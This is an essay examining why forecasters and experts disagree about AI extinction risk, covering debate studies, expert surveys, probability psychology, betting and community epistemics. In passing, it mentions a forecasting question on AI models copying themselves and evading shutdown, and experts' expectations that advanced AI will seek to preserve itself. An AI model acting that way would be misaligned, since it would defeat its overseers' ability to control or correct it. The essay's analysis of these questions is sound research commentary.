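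The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
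|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the subject was in the news.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the continued disagreement well either. In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments mostly as the other group had made them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed one exception, which was that the sceptics' summary left out a concerned participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts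 think about existential risks*, Karger said he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours, although nobody has tried this.

### Why no single answer would close the gap

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all concerning 2030 or earlier, and turned the best into forecasting questions. The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

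The study works through the answers of one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives a 15% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, and Yael gives 31.5%. If we weight the two outcomes using a probability between theirs, the expected gap between their risk estimates shrinks by only about one percentage point, or 5%. It shrinks because Yael would worry less if evaluators didn't find the abilities, but the two would disagree more than before if evaluators did find them.

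Part of this result is arithmetic. Consistent forecasters can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction, or they would have done so already. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by 31.5% and 68.5%, average 22.9%, Yael's starting estimate. A crux can therefore narrow the expected gap between two such people only if they disagree about how likely the crux event is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. A surprise could still move people a long way. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

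Some popular topics of argument were irrelevant. The median participant on either side would not have changed their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them. Among the questions for 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is conformity, because when someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, good new evidence has probably turned up.

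People may not be very good at predicting what would change their minds. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters with large and increasing death tolls would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. When the group considered the question again for about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. The concerned group also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but news about policy lowered several of those estimates shortly afterwards.

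### Disagreement about when, and about how bad

Concerned participants and sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that robotics would lag behind, that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely.

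The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

| Period | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Karger takes this to mean that both groups are worried but disagree strongly about timing. That is partly right, but the wider definition matters too. The concerned group's final estimate of the risk by 2100 is more than 150 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times as high for the broader set of outcomes. In percentage points, however, widening the definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduces it to 10. So the groups disagree about how soon AI will do terrible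 harm and about whether that harm would end humanity. I would not read much into their agreement about the year 3000, because neither group knows anything about that year.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute some of the remaining disagreement to general worldview, though they describe its role without quantifying it. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something cleverer.

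In the tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so their views on AI can't fully explain the disagreement. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. Or they may only differ in how they use the bottom of the probability scale, since someone reluctant to write anything below 1% will look worried about everything. Personality is an even more speculative explanation, because nobody gave the participants a personality test. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

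### What AI experts know about the arguments

The sceptics in that study were unusual people who were willing to spend two weeks' working time on the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at a more ordinary group. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors of papers at a leading conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Only around ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field belonged to. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these four:

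| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI that beats the best human scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

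Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. These clusters are correlations between opinions, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

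The survey also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. This idea is central to the case for worrying, yet 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The least concerned people were the least familiar with the safety terms, while the most concerned knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

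Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. But the survey can't show that knowledge produces concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job. The debate study suggests that explanation has a limited effect. Its sceptics learned the arguments well enough to repeat them, yet their median estimate of the risk only went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may explain why some experts have never given the risk much thought, but others studied it closely and remained unconvinced.

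### How people handle very small numbers

It is not always clear how firmly someone means an estimate of 0.1%. In the tournament's public survey, college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI fell sharply when researchers asked for odds, as did their estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100.

| Cause of extinction | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
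|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The estimate for AI was 40% of the total under the first method and 50% under the second. People apparently had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but hardly any idea of how likely extinction is.

The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows which mattered more. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom had settled views, and on its superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the experts' estimates enormously. Readers proposed experiments to separate the two causes, such as asking for odds but giving familiar examples like the 1 in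 6 chance of rolling a five.

Earlier experiments also suggest that people need comparisons to make sense of very small probabilities. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told people about a chemical plant whose yearly chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures judged the plant about equally risky, regardless of which figure they saw. They needed detailed comparisons with other risks to recognize even a hundredfold difference.

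A different problem arises when people know the probability and have to act on it. Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) reports that 72% of people preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, although the two have the same expected value. When the amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. In both cases, they acted as if 1 in 1,000 were more than it is. Psychologists call this probability weighting. In a 1992 paper, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices, which for losses is

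**weight = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)**

where *p* is the stated probability.

| Stated probability of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

A typical person in these experiments therefore weights a 1% risk about four times as heavily as expected value would. The formula describes how much a probability counts in a choice, so someone can overweight a 1% risk while believing it is exactly 1%.

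The formula becomes unreliable for very small probabilities. The insurance studies that Wilkinson cites suggest that people may ignore such probabilities altogether. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) found that when the chance of loss was 1%, many people bid nothing for insurance while others bid far more than the expected loss, so very few bids would be close to the average.

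Whether people treat a small risk as zero also depends on how someone presents it. In the 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of dying on a single car journey was about 1 in 3.5 million, and others that the chance over a lifetime of driving was about 1 in 100. Both figures describe the same danger, but the people who heard the lifetime figure viewed seat belts more favourably.

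The experiments make it plausible that one member of the public could hear "1%" and round it to zero while another inflates it. But they involved modest sums or familiar accidents, so using them to explain why sceptics and worried people disagree about extinction from AI is conjecture. Rounding to zero also fits the sceptics in the debate study badly. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and several others found their own low estimates worrying.

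### Four different disagreements

Some people are unpersuaded because they think the probability of an AI catastrophe is low. Better evidence about AI could change their minds. Researchers have measured this disagreement better than the others, though the size of the gap depends on which outcome they ask about and by what date.

Other people think that the worried side has the burden of proof and hasn't met it. One reader of the debate study's results suggested that this burden explains why the concerned participants relied on long theoretical arguments. Sceptics can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their good judgement is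 a bad sign. Both readers can be right, because needing a long argument doesn't make it more reliable.

In terms of probability, the burden of proof depends largely on people's initial estimates. Suppose two people agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The person who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% moves to 1%, and the person who put it at 20% moves to 71%. They end up 70 percentage points apart even though they agree about the evidence.

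People also differ in how much they trust abstract argument compared with a track record, and the debate study measured this for AI. If experts chosen by the concerned group found wide agreement on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The finding about AI systems that copy themselves and evade shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold but leave the median concerned participant's at 25%. Nobody has shown that the groups differ in this way on other subjects. A third reader pointed out that if the concerned participants trust long arguments only about AI, that might be special pleading.

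People who judge risks from experience often give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Roughly two-thirds of those who read the odds took the certain loss, compared with fewer than a third of those who had to learn the odds by trying out the options. Many in the second group had seldom or never seen the big loss, since seven tries at a 10% chance will miss it nearly half the time. Sceptics who rely on humanity's long survival may be making a similar mistake. That is a conjecture, and it doesn't show that the arguments on the other side are sound.

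Finally, people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether to multiply them. Neither the debate study nor Field's survey measured how common this is. The opposite also happens, as when one sceptic in the debate study said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. One way to test why someone is unpersuaded is to ask them to suppose that the risk is definitely 10% and that a particular project would definitely remove a tenth of it. If they would then support the project, they doubted the numbers or the arguments behind them. If they still wouldn't, they may be objecting to the use of expected value itself, and more evidence about AI is unlikely to persuade them.

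## The reasoning habits of rationalists and effective altruists

Rationalists and effective altruists have deliberately adopted several reasoning habits, including multiplying a guessed probability by a large loss. Each habit guards against a common mistake, though each can go wrong in its own way. Critics often accept the aims but object to what happens when a small, close-knit group applies these habits to a subject where people rarely find out that they were wrong.

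### Numbers in place of words

The most basic habit is stating probabilities as numbers. When a forecaster says "likely", one listener may hear 60% and another 90%, and the forecaster can later claim to have meant either. A number prevents this, but it can be mistaken for a measurement. In *Epistemics part 1 introduction* (2023), on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad asks whether stating probabilities makes people sound more certain than they are and pulls the community towards a shared figure without good reason.

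After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, current and former employees of AI companies began publicly comparing their estimates of the chance of human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likened this to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory, where people put probabilities on things they have no way to estimate. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz calls such predictions guesses influenced by what the forecaster wants, and thinks they vary so much because nobody knows the answer. Yet Véliz also thinks the superforecasters, who put extinction by AI at 0.38%, were probably closer to the truth than a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. It would be hard to compare the two groups if they had only said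 "unlikely" and "quite possible".

Effective altruists also make rough calculations with guessed inputs. Writing out the steps makes people consider the size of a problem as well as how moving it is, and it helps critics see which input to dispute. But errors in the inputs compound, as they do with Carlsmith's premises. Suppose a calculation multiplies six inputs, each typically off by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about 15. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 3^6, or 729. The errors are unlikely to be independent when one person guesses all six inputs and already cares about the result.

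In calibration training, people answer a long series of questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and then see how often they were right. It aims to reduce the kind of overconfidence that psychologists measured in the 1970s. But good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question will be perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, without giving any information about which ones. The exercises also use questions with known answers, so a person's good score is weak evidence that their forecast for 2070 is reliable.

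Publishing dated forecasts makes it harder for people to rewrite their predictions in hindsight, but they can still keep moving the date. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) complained that the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario had moved their date to 2029, and that the forecast for human-level AI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. Bouchard compared this to Elon Musk, who said for about seven years running that self-driving Teslas were roughly a year away.

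A good forecaster should change a forecast when the evidence changes, and Bouchard admits that it is hard to say when reasonable adjustment becomes an excuse. One useful check is whether the changes go in both directions, since consistent forecasters can't expect to keep revising the same way. Some forecast dates have become earlier since Bouchard wrote, including Davidson's for automated AI research, and developments over the past year count against Bouchard's claim that businesses could do little of practical value with generative AI.

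### Bets and markets

Betting should discourage people from claiming more than they believe, because they lose money if they're wrong. Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan pays them first. He made a bet like this with Yudkowsky in 2017, and announced a second one, with Greg Colburn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Caplan has paid Colburn $250. If there are still people on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030, Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation.

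The bet is in effect a loan. Doubling the money in less than four years means interest of at least 19% a year after inflation. A bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so someone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate has no financial reason to accept Caplan's terms, however likely they think the end of the world is. The bet shows that Colburn will pay something to stand by his view, but not what probability he puts on the world ending.

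Caplan adds that he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. That is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom. But for someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 10%, the possibility of never having to repay is equivalent to lowering the annual interest rate by only about three percentage points, and they would still have a 90% chance of being left with the debt.

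Sceptics sometimes offer bets too. The essayist Freddie deBoer complains that nobody takes scepticism about AI seriously any more without a wager, so in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* he proposed one covering the next three years. A bet about AI's ordinary effects is easier to arrange than one about extinction because both sides expect to be alive to settle it.

The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in *Is AI safe?* (2023) that the risk of doom did not show up in market prices. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he told worried people to buy put options that are far "out of the money". A put option is a right to sell something at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only if the market falls a long way. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options and otherwise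 investing normally. He suspects that people who won't do this know, deep down, that AI won't be so bad.

The journalist Tom Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, but he sees some risk that it kills everyone. Betting against the market, he argued, would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm before everyone dies, when such bets would pay off.

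Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that people worried about AI have given him plenty of investment advice, most of it optimistic. He followed their advice to buy Nvidia shares, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommend options that pay if the whole market shoots up. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this has a real chance of ending in extinction, but the first belief matters more to an investor. The opposite view, in market terms, is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that they and the AI optimists would invest in much the same way, and he predicted that his answer would not satisfy Cowen.

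Cowen had a reason not to be, since he was suggesting that people buy the puts as well as the Nvidia shares. Whether they should depends on how soon they expect disaster. Suppose that $10,000 buys options that will pay $200,000 if the market crashes this year, and that half of all AI catastrophes would start with such a crash.

| Belief about AI catastrophe | Chance per year | Added chance of a crash | Added expected payout |
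|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years | about 1% | 0.5% | $1,000 |
| 30% over three years | about 10% | 5% | $10,000 |

In the top row, fear of AI adds only a tenth of the options' cost to their expected payout. That gain disappears if the options are slightly overpriced or if a boom makes ordinary crashes less likely. In the bottom row, fear of AI adds enough to cover the options' full cost. Cowen's challenge is therefore reasonable for people who expect catastrophe within a few years and expect to see it coming, but much weaker against someone with a p(doom) of 10% spread over decades.

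Markets put a price on some of the milder dangers. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that shares in the cyber-security company CrowdStrike more than doubled in six months, partly because of fears of AI-enabled hacking. But buying protection against extinction is pointless, because the seller wouldn't be alive to pay. Calm markets are therefore weak evidence about the risk of extinction, though they do suggest that investors don't expect years of visible chaos first.

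Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* describes how the blogger came to agree with people worried about AI that their beliefs are hard to bet on. The blogger had suspected they were wrong about this, but accepted that there is little to bet on if you can't say what will happen or when. This excuses them from betting, but a belief too vague to bet on is also hard to test.

### Following an argument to an odd conclusion

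When an argument's conclusion sounds strange, many people reject the argument, but rationalists and effective altruists try to find the faulty step, and to accept the conclusion if they can't. This protects them from assuming that the future will look like the present. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert imagine someone in 1750 predicting that people would walk on the Moon, that millions would travel through the sky each day and that smallpox would disappear. These predictions would have sounded absurd, and the forecaster could have offered little evidence for them.

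They also acknowledge that thousands of equally absurd predictions would have been false. Thorstad, their guest, compares the true ones to needles in a haystack and asks how often people mistake hay for a needle. Suppose one strange claim in 1,000 is true, and a careful group accepts 90% of the true ones and only 5% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 strange claims, it will accept 9 that are true and about 500 that are false, so fewer than 2% of the claims it accepts will be true. For most of them to be true, it would have to accept fewer than one in every 1,100 false claims.

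By the expected value argument, a 2% chance may still be worth acting on if enough is at stake. Thorstad answers that searching for such long shots has a downside. He imagines a foundation in the 1930s that withholds its grain during the Depression to save it for future people, with no clear idea of how it will help them. The foundation might have tried to prevent the Second World War, but he thinks it could easily have funded eugenics, which was popular with wealthy Americans at the time.

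An argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has found yet. Sempere gives the example of an argument many people find convincing, that taxing the value of land does no economic harm because people can't make more or less land in response. But somebody has to work out what the land is worth without the buildings on it, and that step might cause harm. He thinks arguments about AI rely on equally slippery concepts. Some of the older ones that influenced him were about programs that reason towards a fixed goal, and he isn't sure how many of them apply to today's systems, which learn from data.

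### Who stays to argue

Sempere worries more about which arguments people get to hear. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and no comparable group has spent as long on the case against. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics. A believer who has studied the standard objections can answer all of them. Most critics have never heard those answers, because people who think a religion is false rarely spend their careers refuting it.

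Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument about AI and 900 reject it. If one in ten of those persuaded goes to work on the subject, and only one of the 900 writes a rebuttal, a newcomer will find ten writers on one side and one on the other. This can happen even if everyone is honest. The lone critic will probably also have the weaker case, having spent days on it rather than years.

The forecasters who made the comparison with religion saw its limits. Biologists have a ready answer to every creationist objection, and they are right about evolution. New scientific theories also often start with a few committed supporters. So selection is a reason to give less weight to one side's success in debates, but it doesn't show which side is correct. It also can't easily explain why AI researchers in general, most of whom have never belonged to either community, gave a median of 10% in the latest AI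 Impacts survey.

Social pressure is harder to excuse. Sempere felt it over Soares's criticism of Carlsmith's method, and he noticed that people often became more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. They may have learned more there, but leaving their usual surroundings makes people more open to many kinds of belief, including false ones.

Sempere quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on clear thinking. After leaving, the co-founder said the workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people afraid of AI and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. This is one former insider's account, and Sempere doesn't assume that other organisations behave the same way. An instructor at a youth camp formerly connected with the centre told him that the camp separated from it after 2019 and tried to correct such problems.

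### Forums and journals

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that the ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge reinforce each other. In their example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career based on what people say there and takes a job at an AI company. The student then reads safety papers on the same forums, and at every stage gets evidence, friends and career opportunities from the same people.

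This is not quite a closed system. Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that outsiders came in too, including professors who took a grant without looking into the ideas behind it. Others told Ahmed that they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Most academic fields also train and employ people who come to share their assumptions. It matters more whether outsiders can check the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules meant to make that easier, such as requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of adversarial tests.

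Researchers usually get outsiders to check their work through journals, where independent experts review a paper anonymously and can demand changes or reject it. Thorstad objects that effective altruists often publish in forums and reports instead, where there may be no reviewers, or only sympathetic ones who can't stop publication. These works then cite one another, which can make a few people's opinion look like a consensus.

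The usual reply is that journals are too slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months in this field is like three years elsewhere. Reviewing in computer science can also be poor, and one leading conference has condemned reviewers for handing the work to ChatGPT. The delay is a good reason to skip peer review for a paper about a model that will soon be obsolete, but not for an argument about superintelligence that people have been making for twenty years.

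Skipping outside review has caused problems. Specialists in language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream literature. Transformer also cites researchers who compare work on scheming AI to ape-language studies from fifty years ago, which were well meant but undermined by confirmation bias and insularity.

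Thorstad's own experience complicates the case for journals. He told Pierson and Gibert about an editor who worried that publishing a takedown of these arguments would lend them legitimacy. Colleagues often thank him for the work but suggest that he do it somewhere else. If journals reject the criticism as well as the claims, the absence of either from journals is weak evidence about its quality. Carlsmith's report was not published in a journal, but it received ten public reviews.

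Peer review might not settle how large the risk is. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Thorstad said that, if he had to give a number, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower. He points out that many species last for millions of years, and that the only mammal he can name that died out from a pandemic is a rat that lived on a single island. When Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, Thorstad said that he just means implausible, and that the argument then mostly comes back to people's starting assumptions. Reviewers have starting assumptions too, and past extinctions are not much help in judging a danger that no earlier species could have created.

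### Money and deference

A few donors pay for much of this research. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Thorstad thinks such money can distort research, even if nobody intends it to, by drawing scholars towards the funder's favourite topics and lending prestige to ideas that might not otherwise have earned it. Funders also tend to reward work that they find convincing.

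In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the study of existential risk. They said senior scholars had told them privately that critics of central figures could lose their funding, and that some had tried to stop publication. They didn't know whether the fear was justified, but it can silence people even if it isn't. Others in the movement helped them improve the paper, and a prominent effective altruist responded by offering to fund more criticism.

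Some of the money goes to critics, as in the contest Bates entered. Thorstad says one of his critical papers had support from a fund whose decisions Yudkowsky can influence. Government agencies had little interest in alignment research, so without these donors there would have been much less work to criticise. But a few grants to critics don't remove the worry, because researchers can't tell in advance which criticisms a funder will welcome.

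People also defer to one another. If ten people say 30% but nine of them took the figure from the tenth, the group has only one independent estimate. Someone's wish to do good is not a reason to trust their forecasts. Trammell (2023) notes in *Ingroup Deference* that effective altruists, who are supposed to have only a goal in common, also share unusual beliefs on subjects such as the chance that AI will kill everyone.

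Yudkowsky is the most famous person rationalists and effective altruists might defer to. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) warned against giving Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who have thought about AI for a long time. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably by 2008 or 2010.

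In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a small group with modest computing power would find a key insight, and its AI would then rewrite itself and rapidly become more capable. He suggested that economic output might then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. His reasons included the small size of the human genome and the large gap between people and chimpanzees. Garfinkel considers these reasons far too weak for such a claim. Hanson had emphasized data and computing power more, and AI has since depended on enormous amounts of both.

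Garfinkel says that he chose the examples because they were bad and that a full record would look better. Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped the post's claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. Some readers preferred to treat Yudkowsky as a source of important ideas while discounting his confidence. That seems sensible, since having an original idea and putting the right probability on it are different skills.

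A blogger who now works for the research group Forethought offers a more general defence in *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*. He once wondered whether anyone had carefully vetted the movement's main ideas, but he says he has grown more impressed as he has got to know its leaders. His testimony is useful because he has watched them work, but Sempere would expect people who are impressed by the movement to be the ones who stay and take jobs in it.

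### What Matthews took back

The best-known convert is Matthews, who in 2015 attacked the movement's interest in AI. In April 2026 he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving.

Matthews concedes that he should have taken powerful AI seriously before it existed. At the 2015 conference he had met Chris Olah, who went on to found much of interpretability research and co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of the company's model, Claude. They bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important, and it did. He had assumed that if the concern were sound, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed. He also admits he was prejudiced against anything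 that sounded like futurism.

He now trusts this community much more and will listen to a strange prediction before rejecting it. He does not say that he should have accepted anyone's estimate of the danger. The people he met disagreed about that then and still do. He remains extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% economic growth a year and doesn't expect AI-run robot factories in the desert soon.

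Matthews's recent evidence includes forecasts for 2025 by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of this community. He says the forecasts were very accurate, except that they mostly expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion. This is a good record on the speed and scale of AI development, but it includes no forecasts of catastrophe.

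Suppose that in 2015 someone gave a 60% chance that AI would fizzle out, 30% that it would become powerful and stay safe, and 10% that it would become powerful and cause a catastrophe. Once AI can no longer fizzle out, the other two probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. The risk is two and a half times as high, so someone who dismissed it because they expected AI to fail should now be more worried. But catastrophe is still one-third as likely as the safe outcome, so progress alone doesn't show who was right about that ratio.

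Effective altruists get credit for having worried about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI before most people did. Thorstad argues that their more distinctive claim was that these might end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and neither has done so. He is right that a smaller disaster doesn't confirm the larger claim, but humanity's survival to 2026 doesn't refute a forecast of extinction by 2100 either.

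### Helping the prediction come true

Some people think those who worried early about AI made the danger worse. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj points out that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned language models into useful assistants. Effective altruists also helped show that models improve predictably with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training them. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer for a single model, though many colleagues were sceptical. He later left and co-founded Anthropic, which became a leading competitor.

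The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who spent ten years in these circles before becoming a critic, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of them. If that is right, the community's success in predicting powerful AI is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting, because some of the people predicting it were also building it.

henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Transformer notes that when OpenAI made its breakthrough with GPT in 2018, training a language model took only a handful of graphics chips, so in theory a university lab could have done it. Others might have made the same breakthrough a little later. Some readers of Matthews's essay applied the same doubt to the community's achievements, arguing that companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway because customers dislike products they can't understand.

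### Remembering the misses

People more easily remember the forecasters who were right, partly because those forecasters become famous. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of technological optimists from the 1990s who influenced both Bostrom and the early rationalists, as a case where this style of speculation went badly wrong, most clearly about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology so much that he thought building superintelligence first was the only way to escape the danger, which was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. He later concluded that superintelligence was the threat.

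| Prediction or warning | Made | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction the likely result | 1999 | Wrong |
| A small team builds AI beyond human level, probably by 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| AI takes off from one small team with little computing power | 2008 | Looks wrong |
| The world should prepare for a major pandemic | Before 2020 | Right |
| AI could soon become hugely important | By 2015 | Right |
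| $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2026 | 2024 | Too low |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe this century | Since the 2000s | Unknown |

This table can't provide a reliable success rate, because critics chose most of the failures and admirers chose most of the successes. The first three rows also come from one man. Those rows and the last one all concern a sudden and drastic change caused by a technology that did not yet exist when the warnings began. The successes are mostly about whether something deserved attention or how fast an existing trend would continue.

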